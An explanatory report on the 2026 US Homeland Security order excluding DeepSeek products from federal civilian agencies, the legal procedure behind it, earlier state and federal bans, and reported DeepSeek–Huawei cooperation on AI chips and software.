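# The US order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems and the DeepSeek–Huawei chip reports of October 2026

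## DeepSeek, Huawei and the layers of an AI system

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order that bars the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, which are the executive branch agencies outside defense and intelligence. The news broke a couple of days after DeepSeek's newest model came out (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*). That month, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was working closely with the Chinese technology company Huawei on designing future AI chips.

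The order limits what the American government may use, while the chip report concerns the hardware Chinese AI may run on in a few years. Both are relevant to how far American and Chinese AI are separating into different hardware and software. An AI service depends on several layers, which engineers call a stack, and the two countries' systems can separate at one layer without separating at the next.

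### The two companies

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup whose chief executive is Liang Wenfeng. It drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its main models in late 2026 belong to the V4 family. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper, describes two of them, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Both models can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

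DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro in April and the official version on August 13. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described the company as trying to regain ground on fast-moving Chinese rivals while hiring, adding computing capacity and raising money. In its technical paper, DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and estimated that it trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months. That estimate applies to the April preview, and DeepSeek and its American rivals have since released newer models.

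One of those is V4.1-Flash, released on September 10. It has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and can read images. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), it beat two Chinese rivals, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, on several benchmarks, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. The October release, V4.1-Flash-1017 (the number is the date), was an update of this model. DeepSeek (2026) describes it as stronger, quicker to finish tasks and less wordy than the September version.

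Huawei, a much older and larger company than DeepSeek, makes telecom equipment and phones and also designs chips. Since 2019 the United States has kept it from buying some of the world's most powerful chips and chipmaking machinery. Its own AI chips are called Ascend. Analysts cited in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, consider the newest series, the Ascend 950, roughly comparable by some measures to the H200 from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market in most of the world.

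In China the two are now close. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's count for the first half of 2026: 678,000 chips from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. The next Chinese suppliers are far behind, with Alibaba's T-Head at 7%, Cambricon at 5%, Kunlunxin at 4% and Hygon at 3%. So Huawei leads the Chinese chip makers by a factor of four and comes second overall. A year earlier Nvidia had shipped about four chips in China for every one of Huawei's. (These are counts of chips, which leave out how powerful each one is.)

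The brokerage Bernstein, which ABC News cites, predicted that Nvidia's share would shrink to about 8% in 2026 and Huawei's would grow to about 50%. Its forecast for Nvidia looks much too low given IDC's count, unless Bernstein was measuring something other than units. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of the year, out of about 2 million in total. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing after June, those chips would make up 8% of the year's market only if that market reached about 8.5 million chips.

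### A question on its way down the stack

Suppose someone types "How long does it take to renew a passport?" into DeepSeek's chatbot. The app or website they see is the product. It adds the earlier conversation to the question, and perhaps some search results, since renewal times change. DeepSeek runs its own search engine and sells access to it at $0.75 per thousand calls. The product then sends all the text to a server.

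There, software cuts the text into tokens and feeds them to the model, which is a very large file of weights and instructions for the arithmetic. Each pass through the arithmetic gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. DeepSeek's models are "mixtures of experts", in which most of the weights sit in separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, about 3%. Another program, the inference framework, groups many users' questions and spreads the work over many chips.

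Each step in the recipe needs a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as a matrix multiplication. With ordinary building blocks, V4 would have needed hundreds of small operations, so DeepSeek's engineers replaced most of them with larger, fused kernels. One of these handles the expert layers. The experts sit on different chips, so the tokens of the passport question must travel to the right chip, go through two stages of multiplication there, and travel back. The kernel divides the experts into waves, so that one wave computes while the tokens for the next are still in transit. Ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this kernel as with strong unfused versions. The engineers validated the scheme on Nvidia and Huawei chips and published the Nvidia version.

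Whether the travel time disappears behind the computing depends on a ratio. Let $C$ be the number of operations a chip can do per second and $B$ the number of bytes per second that its links to other chips can carry. The transfer costs no extra time if

$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{V_{\text{comp}}}{V_{\text{comm}}},$$

where the right side is the amount of computing divided by the amount of data sent. In V4-Pro, each token sent to an expert needs $6hd$ operations and $3h$ bytes, where $h$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and $d$ is the inner width of the expert. The $h$ cancels, which leaves $2d$, or 6,144 operations per byte. A link of one gigabyte per second is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and a chip maker who adds more bandwidth than that gains little for this model. A number that DeepSeek chose when it designed the model thus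 fixes part of what a good chip for it looks like. This is why a model company and a chip company might practice co-design, shaping the chip and the models that will run on it together.

A kernel reaches the chip only through the chip maker's own software: compilers, libraries of ready-made operations, and the programs that load code and move data. Nvidia's is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. A kernel written in CUDA does not run on an Ascend chip. For years engineers tuned most inference frameworks for CUDA, and anyone who wanted to use Ascend had to spend a long time adapting them, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

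One way around this is to write kernels in a higher-level language that can be compiled for either platform. DeepSeek uses TileLang, whose compiler turns a fairly short description of an operation into code for a particular chip. DeepSeek's engineers aligned this compiler with Nvidia's tools so that TileLang kernels could match hand-written CUDA kernels bit for bit. On September 30, DeepSeek announced programming tools for Ascend, developed with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that TileLang was among the tools that gained Ascend support.

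The bottom layer is the chip, whose circuits multiply and add. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel tested has 28 cores for matrix arithmetic and 128 gibibytes of fast memory, which has to hold the chip's portion of the weights. The results go back up through the same layers, and the first word of the answer about passports appears on the screen.

### Hosted service and open weights

The passport question above went to DeepSeek's hosted service, which runs on the company's own servers. People reach it through the website, the app or an API (a programming interface through which other software sends requests). Users of a hosted service send their text to the provider, which decides which version of the model answers. On October 17, DeepSeek switched the website, app and API to V4.1-Flash-1017. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* (杨, 2026) reported that programmers kept the same model name, "deepseek-flash",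 and the same price. Their products therefore began to run on the new model without any change on their side.

DeepSeek put the weights themselves on Hugging Face and ModelScope, an American and a Chinese site for sharing models, on the same day. They carry the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter and resell them with almost no conditions. DeepSeek's download page gives the commands for running the model. One command starts a server on the user's own machine, and the next sends a question to "localhost", the address a computer uses for itself, so the passport question does not have to leave the building. DeepSeek cannot update or take back a downloaded copy.

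Running the model requires a lot of memory. At one byte per parameter, its 552 billion parameters fill about 552 gigabytes, roughly the entire memory of four Ascend 950PR chips like the one Shan and Patel tested, and processing requests takes more. Many users will therefore rent the model from another company that runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, in which case DeepSeek never receives their questions.

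DeepSeek decides with each release whether to open the model's weights. In December the company published a risk-management framework that sets conditions for future models, including restrictions on opening their weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Copies of V4 and V4.1 that people already have would stay in use whatever DeepSeek decides about later models.

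### Pre-training, post-training and inference

All of the above is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Developers first build the model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large body of data, which for V4-Pro was 33 trillion tokens. In post-training, developers refine the model to follow instructions, keep to safety rules and do particular kinds of work.

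Post-training can involve several steps, as it did for DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek first made a separate specialist model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and work as an agent. It trained each specialist on good examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet set criteria. It then trained a single model to match the specialists. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. All the models in this case were DeepSeek's own, whereas the disputes about distillation concern developers who use a competitor's model.

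The stages make different demands on chips. Inference runs the arithmetic in one direction, from question to answer. Training also runs it backward to work out how each weight should change, then combines those changes across all the chips involved, and repeats this process, often for weeks. In June, Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chip makers had done well at inference and struggled with training. The article reported a partial advance. A team that included Huawei had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, an older model than the 950, starting from weights that DeepSeek had already pre-trained.

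Headlines about models "trained on Huawei chips" can therefore mean different things. Using Ascend chips for a small amount of post-training is much weaker evidence of independence from Nvidia than using them to pre-train a leading model from scratch. Two reports concern DeepSeek's plans for Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says that DeepSeek reportedly intends to use Ascend chips to train its next model, V5. In September, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors to expect the first deliveries of Huawei's training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

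### What "separate" would mean

"Separate stacks" could mean anything from a ban on one app to two industries with nothing in common. The table lists what complete separation would require at each layer and what would show that the two countries still share that layer. Government purchasing and private use both concern products, but they have separate rows because an order to agencies doesn't restrict anyone else.

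| Layer | Complete separation | Still shared, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chinese developers pre-train, post-train and run their leading models on Chinese-designed chips; American developers use none of these chips | Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia for at least one of the three stages |
| Programming tools | Engineers write for CUDA or for CANN, and code for one is of no use on the other | The same source code, in TileLang for example, compiles for both |
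| Models | Developers in each country build without the other's weights, published methods or model outputs | Weights, papers or distilled outputs cross the border |
| Government purchasing | Each government keeps the other country's AI out of its systems in every form | Agencies may still use some form of it, such as downloaded weights |
| Private use | Companies and individuals use only AI from their own side | Americans build on Chinese models, or Chinese users on American ones |

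The chip row is based on who designs the chips. Under a stricter test, based on who makes them and whose machines are used, neither country is close to self-sufficient. The supply chain is global, and ABC News points out that no single country can build an advanced AI chip by itself.

Products also share conventions that a list of suppliers would not show. V4-Pro's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and DeepSeek (2026) optimized it for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. An American company can therefore adopt or drop a DeepSeek model with little new code.

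At every layer, being able to do without the other side does not mean having stopped using it. DeepInfer, the inference framework that DeepSeek published in December, runs on both Nvidia's chips and the Ascend 950. According to Chu, it already handles large-scale traffic for V4.1-Flash on Huawei's hardware. That is good evidence that DeepSeek can serve its users from Ascend chips, but judging how far it has moved away from Nvidia would also require knowing the share of its traffic that runs on each company's chips.

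## The order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies

DHS published its order against DeepSeek on October 20, 2026, in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices. James H. Percival II, the department's general counsel, signed the notice. Its appendix reprints Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, which Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued and copied to Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the main provisions of both documents.

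Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets officials bar a risky technology supplier from federal purchasing and make agencies remove products they already have. Congress passed it almost four years before ChatGPT came out, but the regulation that implements it, eCFR's *Part 201-1—General Regulations* (2021), covers all types of cloud services and any software or service with embedded information technology. That would seem to include a chatbot, an API and an office tool with a DeepSeek model inside.

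### What agencies must stop buying and what they must take out

The order excludes DeepSeek from agency purchases and requires agencies to remove what they already have. The exclusion covers information technology products and services from Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. and its affiliates. It took effect as soon as Mullin issued the order. It also applies to agencies' approved product lists, service providers' equipment lists and e-commerce markets, so an employee can't get around it by choosing a DeepSeek product from a catalog the agency cleared earlier.

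Agencies must remove the products of DeepSeek and its affiliates, as well as third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". According to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026), the third-party wording applies to the removal, while the purchasing ban names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. The difference probably matters little in practice, because an agency that bought such a third-party tool would have to remove it at once.

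Finding DeepSeek in third-party products is likely to be the hardest part of the work. An agency can look up any contracts it has with DeepSeek, but a vendor's product may run on a DeepSeek model without showing it to the user. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) called tracking these products a major challenge. The agencies have to do this work themselves, and DHS gave no estimate of the cost.

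The order does not cover Congress, the courts or state governments, because FASCSA orders apply only to executive agencies and, through them, to some contractors. It also excludes the civilian agencies' national security systems and their compartmented information systems, which hold intelligence under especially strict access rules.

Mullin's order leaves out classified networks because he had no authority over them, not because he judged DeepSeek safe there. FASCSA, as published in govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, divides the power to issue orders among three officials. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense covers the Defense Department and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and compartmented systems.

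The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) pointed out that the order does not ban businesses or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek. An American company can still build products with DeepSeek's models, and anyone can keep the app on a private computer. Mullin could not have gone much further under the FASCSA regulation, because the only private parties it binds are federal contractors and subcontractors.

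### From the Council to an order

A FASCSA case begins with the Federal Acquisition Security Council (the Council), an interagency body with a chair from OMB. The regulation gives seats to twelve agencies and offices, including DHS, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Department of Commerce and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS responsible for the security of civilian networks. The Council can open an evaluation when a member refers a supplier, when the head of an agency asks in writing, or when anyone submits information that the Council finds credible. DHS cited the Council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence" in its notice, but the October coverage does not identify who first raised DeepSeek.

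The Council then weighs the supply chain risk, which the regulation defines as the risk that someone could sabotage a product, plant unwanted functions in it or extract data from it to spy on its users or disrupt their work. It may consider a list of factors that dates from 2021, and several of them fit DeepSeek closely. The factors include whether a product sends data outside the United States, what laws apply where the supplier has its headquarters, and how secure any embedded or bundled software is.

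Both the statute and the regulation prohibit an order based solely on foreign ownership of a supplier that otherwise qualifies for federal contracts. DHS therefore had to give other reasons. It cited concerns about where users' data goes and possible vulnerabilities in the models and the app.

If the Council decides to act, it writes a recommendation, which must identify the supplier or product, state which agencies the order should cover, summarize the risk assessment, and describe what agencies would have to do. It must also discuss less intrusive measures and explain why they were not reasonably available. One such measure might have been to block DeepSeek's hosted service but let agencies run downloaded weights on their own machines. The Council can withhold its recommendations from the public, so outsiders may never learn whether it considered this option.

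The supplier can respond before anyone issues an order. The Council must send it a notice with the criteria it used and as much of the evidence as national security and law enforcement allow. The supplier then has 30 days to submit information and arguments against the recommendation. CISA, which handles information for the Council on behalf of DHS, passes the reply to the Council and the three deciding officials. The Council can withdraw its recommendation if the supplier has reduced the risk enough, or on other grounds.

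The regulation requires government employees to keep the notice confidential until an order has been issued and the supplier knows about it. DeepSeek could presumably have made the notice public itself, since the requirement applies to government employees.

Each of the three officials reviews the recommendation and the supplier's reply, then decides whether to issue an order for the systems under their authority. They can delegate this decision only to very senior deputies, and in DeepSeek's case Mullin issued the order himself. An official who issues an order must notify the supplier, the relevant committees and leaders of Congress, CISA, and the interagency committee that deals with barred contractors. Agencies must then comply with the order.

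The issuing official decides whether to publish the order, so the lack of a published order from the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence is only weak evidence that they have not issued one. If all three officials exclude a supplier and their orders together cover the whole government, the General Services Administration and other agencies that run shared federal contracts must help by removing the supplier from those contracts.

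An order lasts until someone rescinds it and must be reviewed at least once a year. The Secretary's first review of the DeepSeek order is due within one year. Mullin or a successor may narrow or lift the order, but the regulation does not let them broaden it by amendment. Extending the ban to another Chinese developer would seem to require a new recommendation, a new notice and 30 days for that company to answer. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer the order names, although security officials have also worried about Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

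A supplier that wants to fight an order has one court to go to. Section 1327, a little further on in govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, gives it 60 days from the day it is notified to petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The court must strike down the order if it finds any of the following:

- the decision was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful
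- it violated a constitutional right
- the official went beyond the powers in the statute
- the evidence, including any classified evidence, does not give it substantial support
- the government did not follow the required procedure.

The government may show classified and other protected evidence to the judges alone, so DeepSeek's lawyers might have to argue against evidence they have never seen. The court also considers only a fixed record: the recommendation, the notice, the supplier's reply, the order with whatever the official relied on, and the notification. If a supplier does not reply within its 30 days, that record will not include its arguments. Only the Supreme Court can review the appeals court's decision.

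The statute bars the other ways to challenge an order, including bid protests, in which companies contest federal contracting decisions. Only a party that has received notice of the order may petition, and the statute requires notice only to suppliers that the order names. An American vendor covered by the third-party wording because its product contains a DeepSeek model would therefore probably struggle to get a hearing.

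The whole scheme has an end date. These sections of the law terminate on December 31, 2033, unless Congress extends them.

### Exceptions and interim safeguards

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must request an exception in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order" and give a "compelling justification". The justification could be based on the national interest or on the harm that removal would do to a mission-critical function. The agency must also describe what it would do instead to reduce the risk. CISA reviews each request and approves or rejects it in writing.

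The regulation lets an agency request an exception to the whole order, to a single provision, or to the order only until compliance becomes practicable. A temporary exception would suit an agency that accepts the ban but must first replace a vendor's tool.

Johnson describes the deadline differently, saying that agencies must submit their requests 60 days in advance. The wording that Bot Mutiny quotes rules this out, because it counts the 60 days from the issuance of the order. Johnson's version would also make little sense, since both bans took effect immediately and there was no later date for a request to precede.

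The 60-day window for requesting an exception closed on September 22, counting from July 24, the release date printed on the order. An agency that discovers in November that a contractor's software relies on DeepSeek has missed the deadline, and under the order's text it should remove the software immediately. CISA might accept a late request, since the 60-day limit comes from the order and the regulation sets no deadline. According to EconoTimes, DHS had not disclosed by late October whether any agency had requested an exception.

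Mullin suggested safeguards for agencies to use until DeepSeek is fully removed. Agencies "are encouraged", but not required, to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on data leaving the relevant systems, and flag unusual activity. Johnson described the steps as protection in case DeepSeek's tools had already compromised an agency's network. DHS reported no confirmed breach in the public order, so the safeguards look like a precaution.

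CISA is involved in almost every stage of this process. It has a seat on the Council that recommends orders, receives the supplier's defense, and decides which agencies may keep using the product.

### The dates

The table shows the main dates. The order gives July 24 as its "Original Release Date", and the dates in June, September and 2027 are calculated from it.

| Date | Event | Days from July 24 |
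|---|---|---|
| June 24, 2026 | Latest day for DeepSeek to receive the Council's notice, if it had the full 30 days to answer | −30 |
| July 24 | Release date on the order; both bans take effect | 0 |
| September 22 | Last day for agencies to request exceptions | 60 |
| October 19 | The notice becomes available for public inspection | 87 |
| October 20 | DHS publishes the notice in the Federal Register | 88 |
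| July 24, 2027 | Latest day for the Secretary's first review | 365 |

Johnson, in the cybersecurity outlet CyberScoop, reports that the notice includes a letter from Mullin that ordered the exclusion on June 26. Other accounts of the same document give a later date, July 24. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) gives it as the date of the signed appendix, and Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes both report that it is listed as the release date. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also places the order in July.

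This report uses July 24 as the date of the order. Mullin may have signed a letter on June 26 and released it four weeks later, or Johnson may have made a mistake. In the published order, DHS did not explain the difference between the dates. If the order dates from June 26, the window for exceptions closed on August 25, and the public learned of the ban 115 days after it was issued. On either date, agencies were under the ban for months before anyone outside government could read the order.

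The delay in publishing the order was lawful. FASCSA required Mullin to tell DeepSeek and Congress when he issued the order, but left publication to his discretion. He could also restrict how agencies handled or shared the text. It is less clear why DHS waited or why it published in October. The delay mattered most to companies that sell to the government, since some may have had DeepSeek models in their products all summer without knowing about the ban.

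### The order and the chip report

The order and The Information's chip report became public in the same month, but Mullin issued the order in July, at least two months before the report appeared, so the order could not have been a response to the published report. The process behind the order began even earlier. If DeepSeek had its full 30 days to answer, the Council had finished its recommendation by about June 24.

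The order was made in July, so it cannot be a response to other events of the autumn either. On September 8 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Bot Mutiny observed that the DHS order does not cite that advisory, which came out more than six weeks after the order. V4.1-Flash-1017 was released two days before the notice became available, but long after the order was made.

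There is no evidence that the chip report influenced when DHS published the notice, although DHS chose the timing and some event in October could have affected it. The risks DHS listed concern user data, Chinese law and the security of DeepSeek's software, and have no obvious connection with who designs Huawei's chips. This is true whether the chip report came out shortly before or shortly after the notice.

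The order also seems unlikely to have pushed DeepSeek toward Huawei, and the two events seem to have separate causes. The order does not affect which chips DeepSeek can buy, so it gave the company little new reason to change its hardware. In its paper on the April preview of V4, DeepSeek had already mentioned a kernel that worked on Huawei chips. That shows only that the company was adapting software to Huawei's hardware, and the reported work on chip design may have started later.

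### China's response and DeepSeek's options

The Chinese government responded on October 20, the day of publication. At a foreign ministry briefing, AFP asked spokesperson Mao Ning about the restrictions and possible transfers of sensitive data to China. Mao replied that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing technology and trade, and promised that China would protect its companies' lawful rights and interests. In the remarks that The Dispute Index and Bot Mutiny quote, Mao did not dispute any particular DHS finding, such as the location of DeepSeek's servers, or announce any countermeasure.

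The Dispute Index pointed out that Mao speaks for the ministry, not for DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny, neither the Federal Register notice nor TechCrunch's report on it included a statement from DeepSeek. If the government followed the procedure, DeepSeek has known about the recommendation since June at the latest and had a chance to contest it privately. Any reply would have gone to CISA, and the regulation protects confidential business information in such replies from release.

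DeepSeek could also challenge the order in court, though the deadline may have passed. None of these October accounts mentions a petition. DeepSeek has 60 days to file one after DHS notifies it, and the law required Mullin to give that notice when he issued the order. If he did so on July 24, the deadline was September 22, the same day as the agencies' deadline for exceptions and four weeks before the order became public. If DeepSeek first received notice on October 20, it has until December 19.

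## Earlier bans and how much agencies used DeepSeek

When Mullin issued the order in July 2026, some federal agencies had already been blocking DeepSeek for almost eighteen months. Each had acted on its own authority, and a December 2025 law covered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Employees who already could not open DeepSeek's website at work probably noticed no difference. The order mattered more to the officials who grant exceptions and to companies that sell software to the government.

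### The first bans

The Navy was among the first to ban DeepSeek. On January 24, 2025, within days of R1's release, it sent service members a memo forbidding them to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", for work or privately. The legal blog Inside Global Tech, which compiled the early bans that February, quotes the Navy's reason as "potential security and ethical concerns" about the model's origin and use.

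A memo does not block access to a website. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Staff Used DeepSeek’s Chatbot for Days Before Block* (2025) reports that employees elsewhere in the Defense Department connected their work computers to Chinese servers to use the chatbot for at least two days. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block the site late on January 28.

Several civilian agencies and the House of Representatives acted in the same week. The table combines accounts from Inside Global Tech, FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* and Engadget's *Commerce Department divisions reportedly ban DeepSeek from government devices*.

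| Body | Date in 2025 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | January 28 | Network block |
| Department of Transportation | January 30 | Network block |
| House of Representatives | About January 30 | No installation on House devices and no official use |
| NASA | January 31 | No use with NASA data or on government devices and networks |
| Department of Energy | January, then a memo in March | Network block, later a ban that included personal devices used to reach its networks |
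| Several bureaus of the Department of Commerce | By March | No access on government equipment |

These measures varied. The Navy prohibited private use, while NASA's memo covered only the agency's own data, devices and networks. The Energy Department allowed exceptions, with conditions, for AI research at its national laboratories. The Agriculture Department used a Microsoft security service that rates sites by risk, and blocked DeepSeek along with other public AI sites. A former official told FedScoop that the Treasury didn't need to name DeepSeek because the department's existing supply chain would already have kept it out.

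Most of these measures dealt with DeepSeek's app and website. A network filter blocks traffic to the addresses on its list but has no effect on a downloaded model running inside another company's product. A Transportation Department official told FedScoop that the department at first had trouble blocking all of the app's web addresses.

States moved almost as quickly. On January 31, Texas became the first to ban DeepSeek from state devices, along with other AI applications affiliated with China. New York followed on February 10 and Virginia on February 11. Virginia's order also forbade anyone, including visitors with private phones, to use DeepSeek's AI through the state's wireless networks. Tennessee had taken a similar step by March 21, according to The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025). These bans still matter for state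 devices, which the federal order does not cover.

### The defense act of December 2025

Congress first banned DeepSeek by statute in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy. The act became law on December 18, 2025, as Public Law 119-60, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Two sections of the act concern DeepSeek.

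Section 1532, as printed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek from Defense Department systems and devices. The requirement also covers AI from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, and from any entity that High-Flyer funds or supports, or in which it owns at least a fifth. The section bars contractors from using this AI on defense contracts, but not in work for other customers. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, and mission-critical functions.

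Section 1532 makes the ban mandatory only for DeepSeek and the High-Flyer group. For other AI developers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the Secretary had to "consider issuing" guidance, and contractors are bound only if the Secretary issues it. Section 1532 alone therefore does not stop a defense contractor from using a model from, say, Moonshot AI. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe the section more broadly, as a general prohibition on AI from those four countries.

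Section 6604 gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until February 16, 2026, to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the national security systems that intelligence agencies or their contractors operate. The standards must include exceptions for research and for national security purposes. The removal requirement is narrower than the one in section 1532. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* refers to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", while section 1532 covers "any artificial intelligence" the company developed. Section 1532's wording would clearly cover downloaded weights on an intelligence agency's own server, but section 6604's might not.

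After the two sections, the largest part of the executive branch without a common rule on DeepSeek was the ordinary systems of civilian agencies, and Mullin's order filled most of that gap. Civilian agencies' national security systems still seem to lack a common rule. The order excludes them, and neither section of the defense act covers those at agencies outside both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. An agency's own block or an unpublished order may cover them.

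### The bills that stayed in committee

Members of Congress had already tried to close the civilian gap in February 2025. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121) on February 7. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill of the same name (S. 765) on February 27 with Republicans Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts.

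S. 765 would have given OMB 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove the DeepSeek application from their information technology. According to Congress Docket, the bill provides exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers, but agencies that use an exception must document how they reduce the risk.

Neither bill got out of committee. Congress Docket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* page for H.R. 1121, archived in June 2026, showed no action after the day the bill was introduced. PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* still listed S. 765 as before the Senate's homeland security committee in September 2026. By then Mullin had issued an order that did most of what the bill proposed, but the public did not know about it.

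Section 6604 of the defense act looks like S. 765 limited to the intelligence agencies. It has nearly the same definition of the application, the same 60 days and similar exceptions. Congress evidently accepted the idea, so the difference in outcome probably has more to do with the type of bill, since a stand-alone bill has no deadline for passage. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call the defense act one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, which makes it a good place to attach AI provisions.

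A third proposal, the *No Adversarial AI Act* (H.R. 4142), would have directed the Council to keep a running list of AI models from adversary countries. John Moolenaar and three colleagues from both parties introduced it on June 25, 2025. Agencies could not have bought or used a listed model without an exception, PYMNTS reported. This bill was also still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act*.

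FASCSA already let the Council act against DeepSeek, but the Council had to handle each supplier separately. The bill would have put models from many Chinese developers on one list.

### How often staff tried to reach DeepSeek

Public evidence on federal use is thin. In late June 2025, FedScoop asked agencies whether their staff had tried to open DeepSeek on government systems, and also spoke to current and former officials. The only count it received came from a Department of Agriculture spokesperson, who reported one attempt since January, which the department's filter blocked.

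That figure covers roughly five months at a department with tens of thousands of employees. It is surprisingly low, given that DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States in late January. Employees may have assumed the site was off limits, or used their own phones. The department may also have counted only some kinds of event. FedScoop reported the spokesperson's answer rather than the underlying logs, so readers can't tell what the department counted as an attempt.

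The count also leaves out the period when use was most likely. The Agriculture Department began blocking DeepSeek on January 28 and did not say whether anyone had tried to reach it before then. The known use at the Pentagon took place in the days before it blocked DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that several employees connected but gave no exact number.

The Justice Department declined to comment, and several other large agencies did not respond. When DeepSeek first became popular, White House staff contacted a number of agencies to ask about their use of it. A former White House AI official told FedScoop that the review was very informal, and nothing significant came of it. One of FedScoop's sources received no inquiry from the office responsible, so the review evidently missed some people who might have known something.

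Network records also don't show DeepSeek use within the vendors' products that the July order covers. If an American company runs DeepSeek's open weights inside a document tool, the traffic goes to that company and looks like ordinary use of an approved product.

FedScoop's count of federal use is about a year older than the order, and no later count appears to be public. By 2026, probably few civilian employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot on government networks, but the number of agency products that contain a DeepSeek model is unknown.

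In 2025, a former government official made a related objection to a formal ban, telling FedScoop that the technology was already restricted and that staff who did use it may have had good reasons. The former official thought Congress would do more good by giving federal workers better AI tools, so they had no reason to use Chinese ones.

### Other governments

South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times's story on the DHS order. As in the early American response, individual agencies blocked access to the service. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Faces Ban on US Government Devices* listed Australia, Italy and Taiwan as countries that had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, and reported investigations in France, South Korea, Ireland and Belgium.

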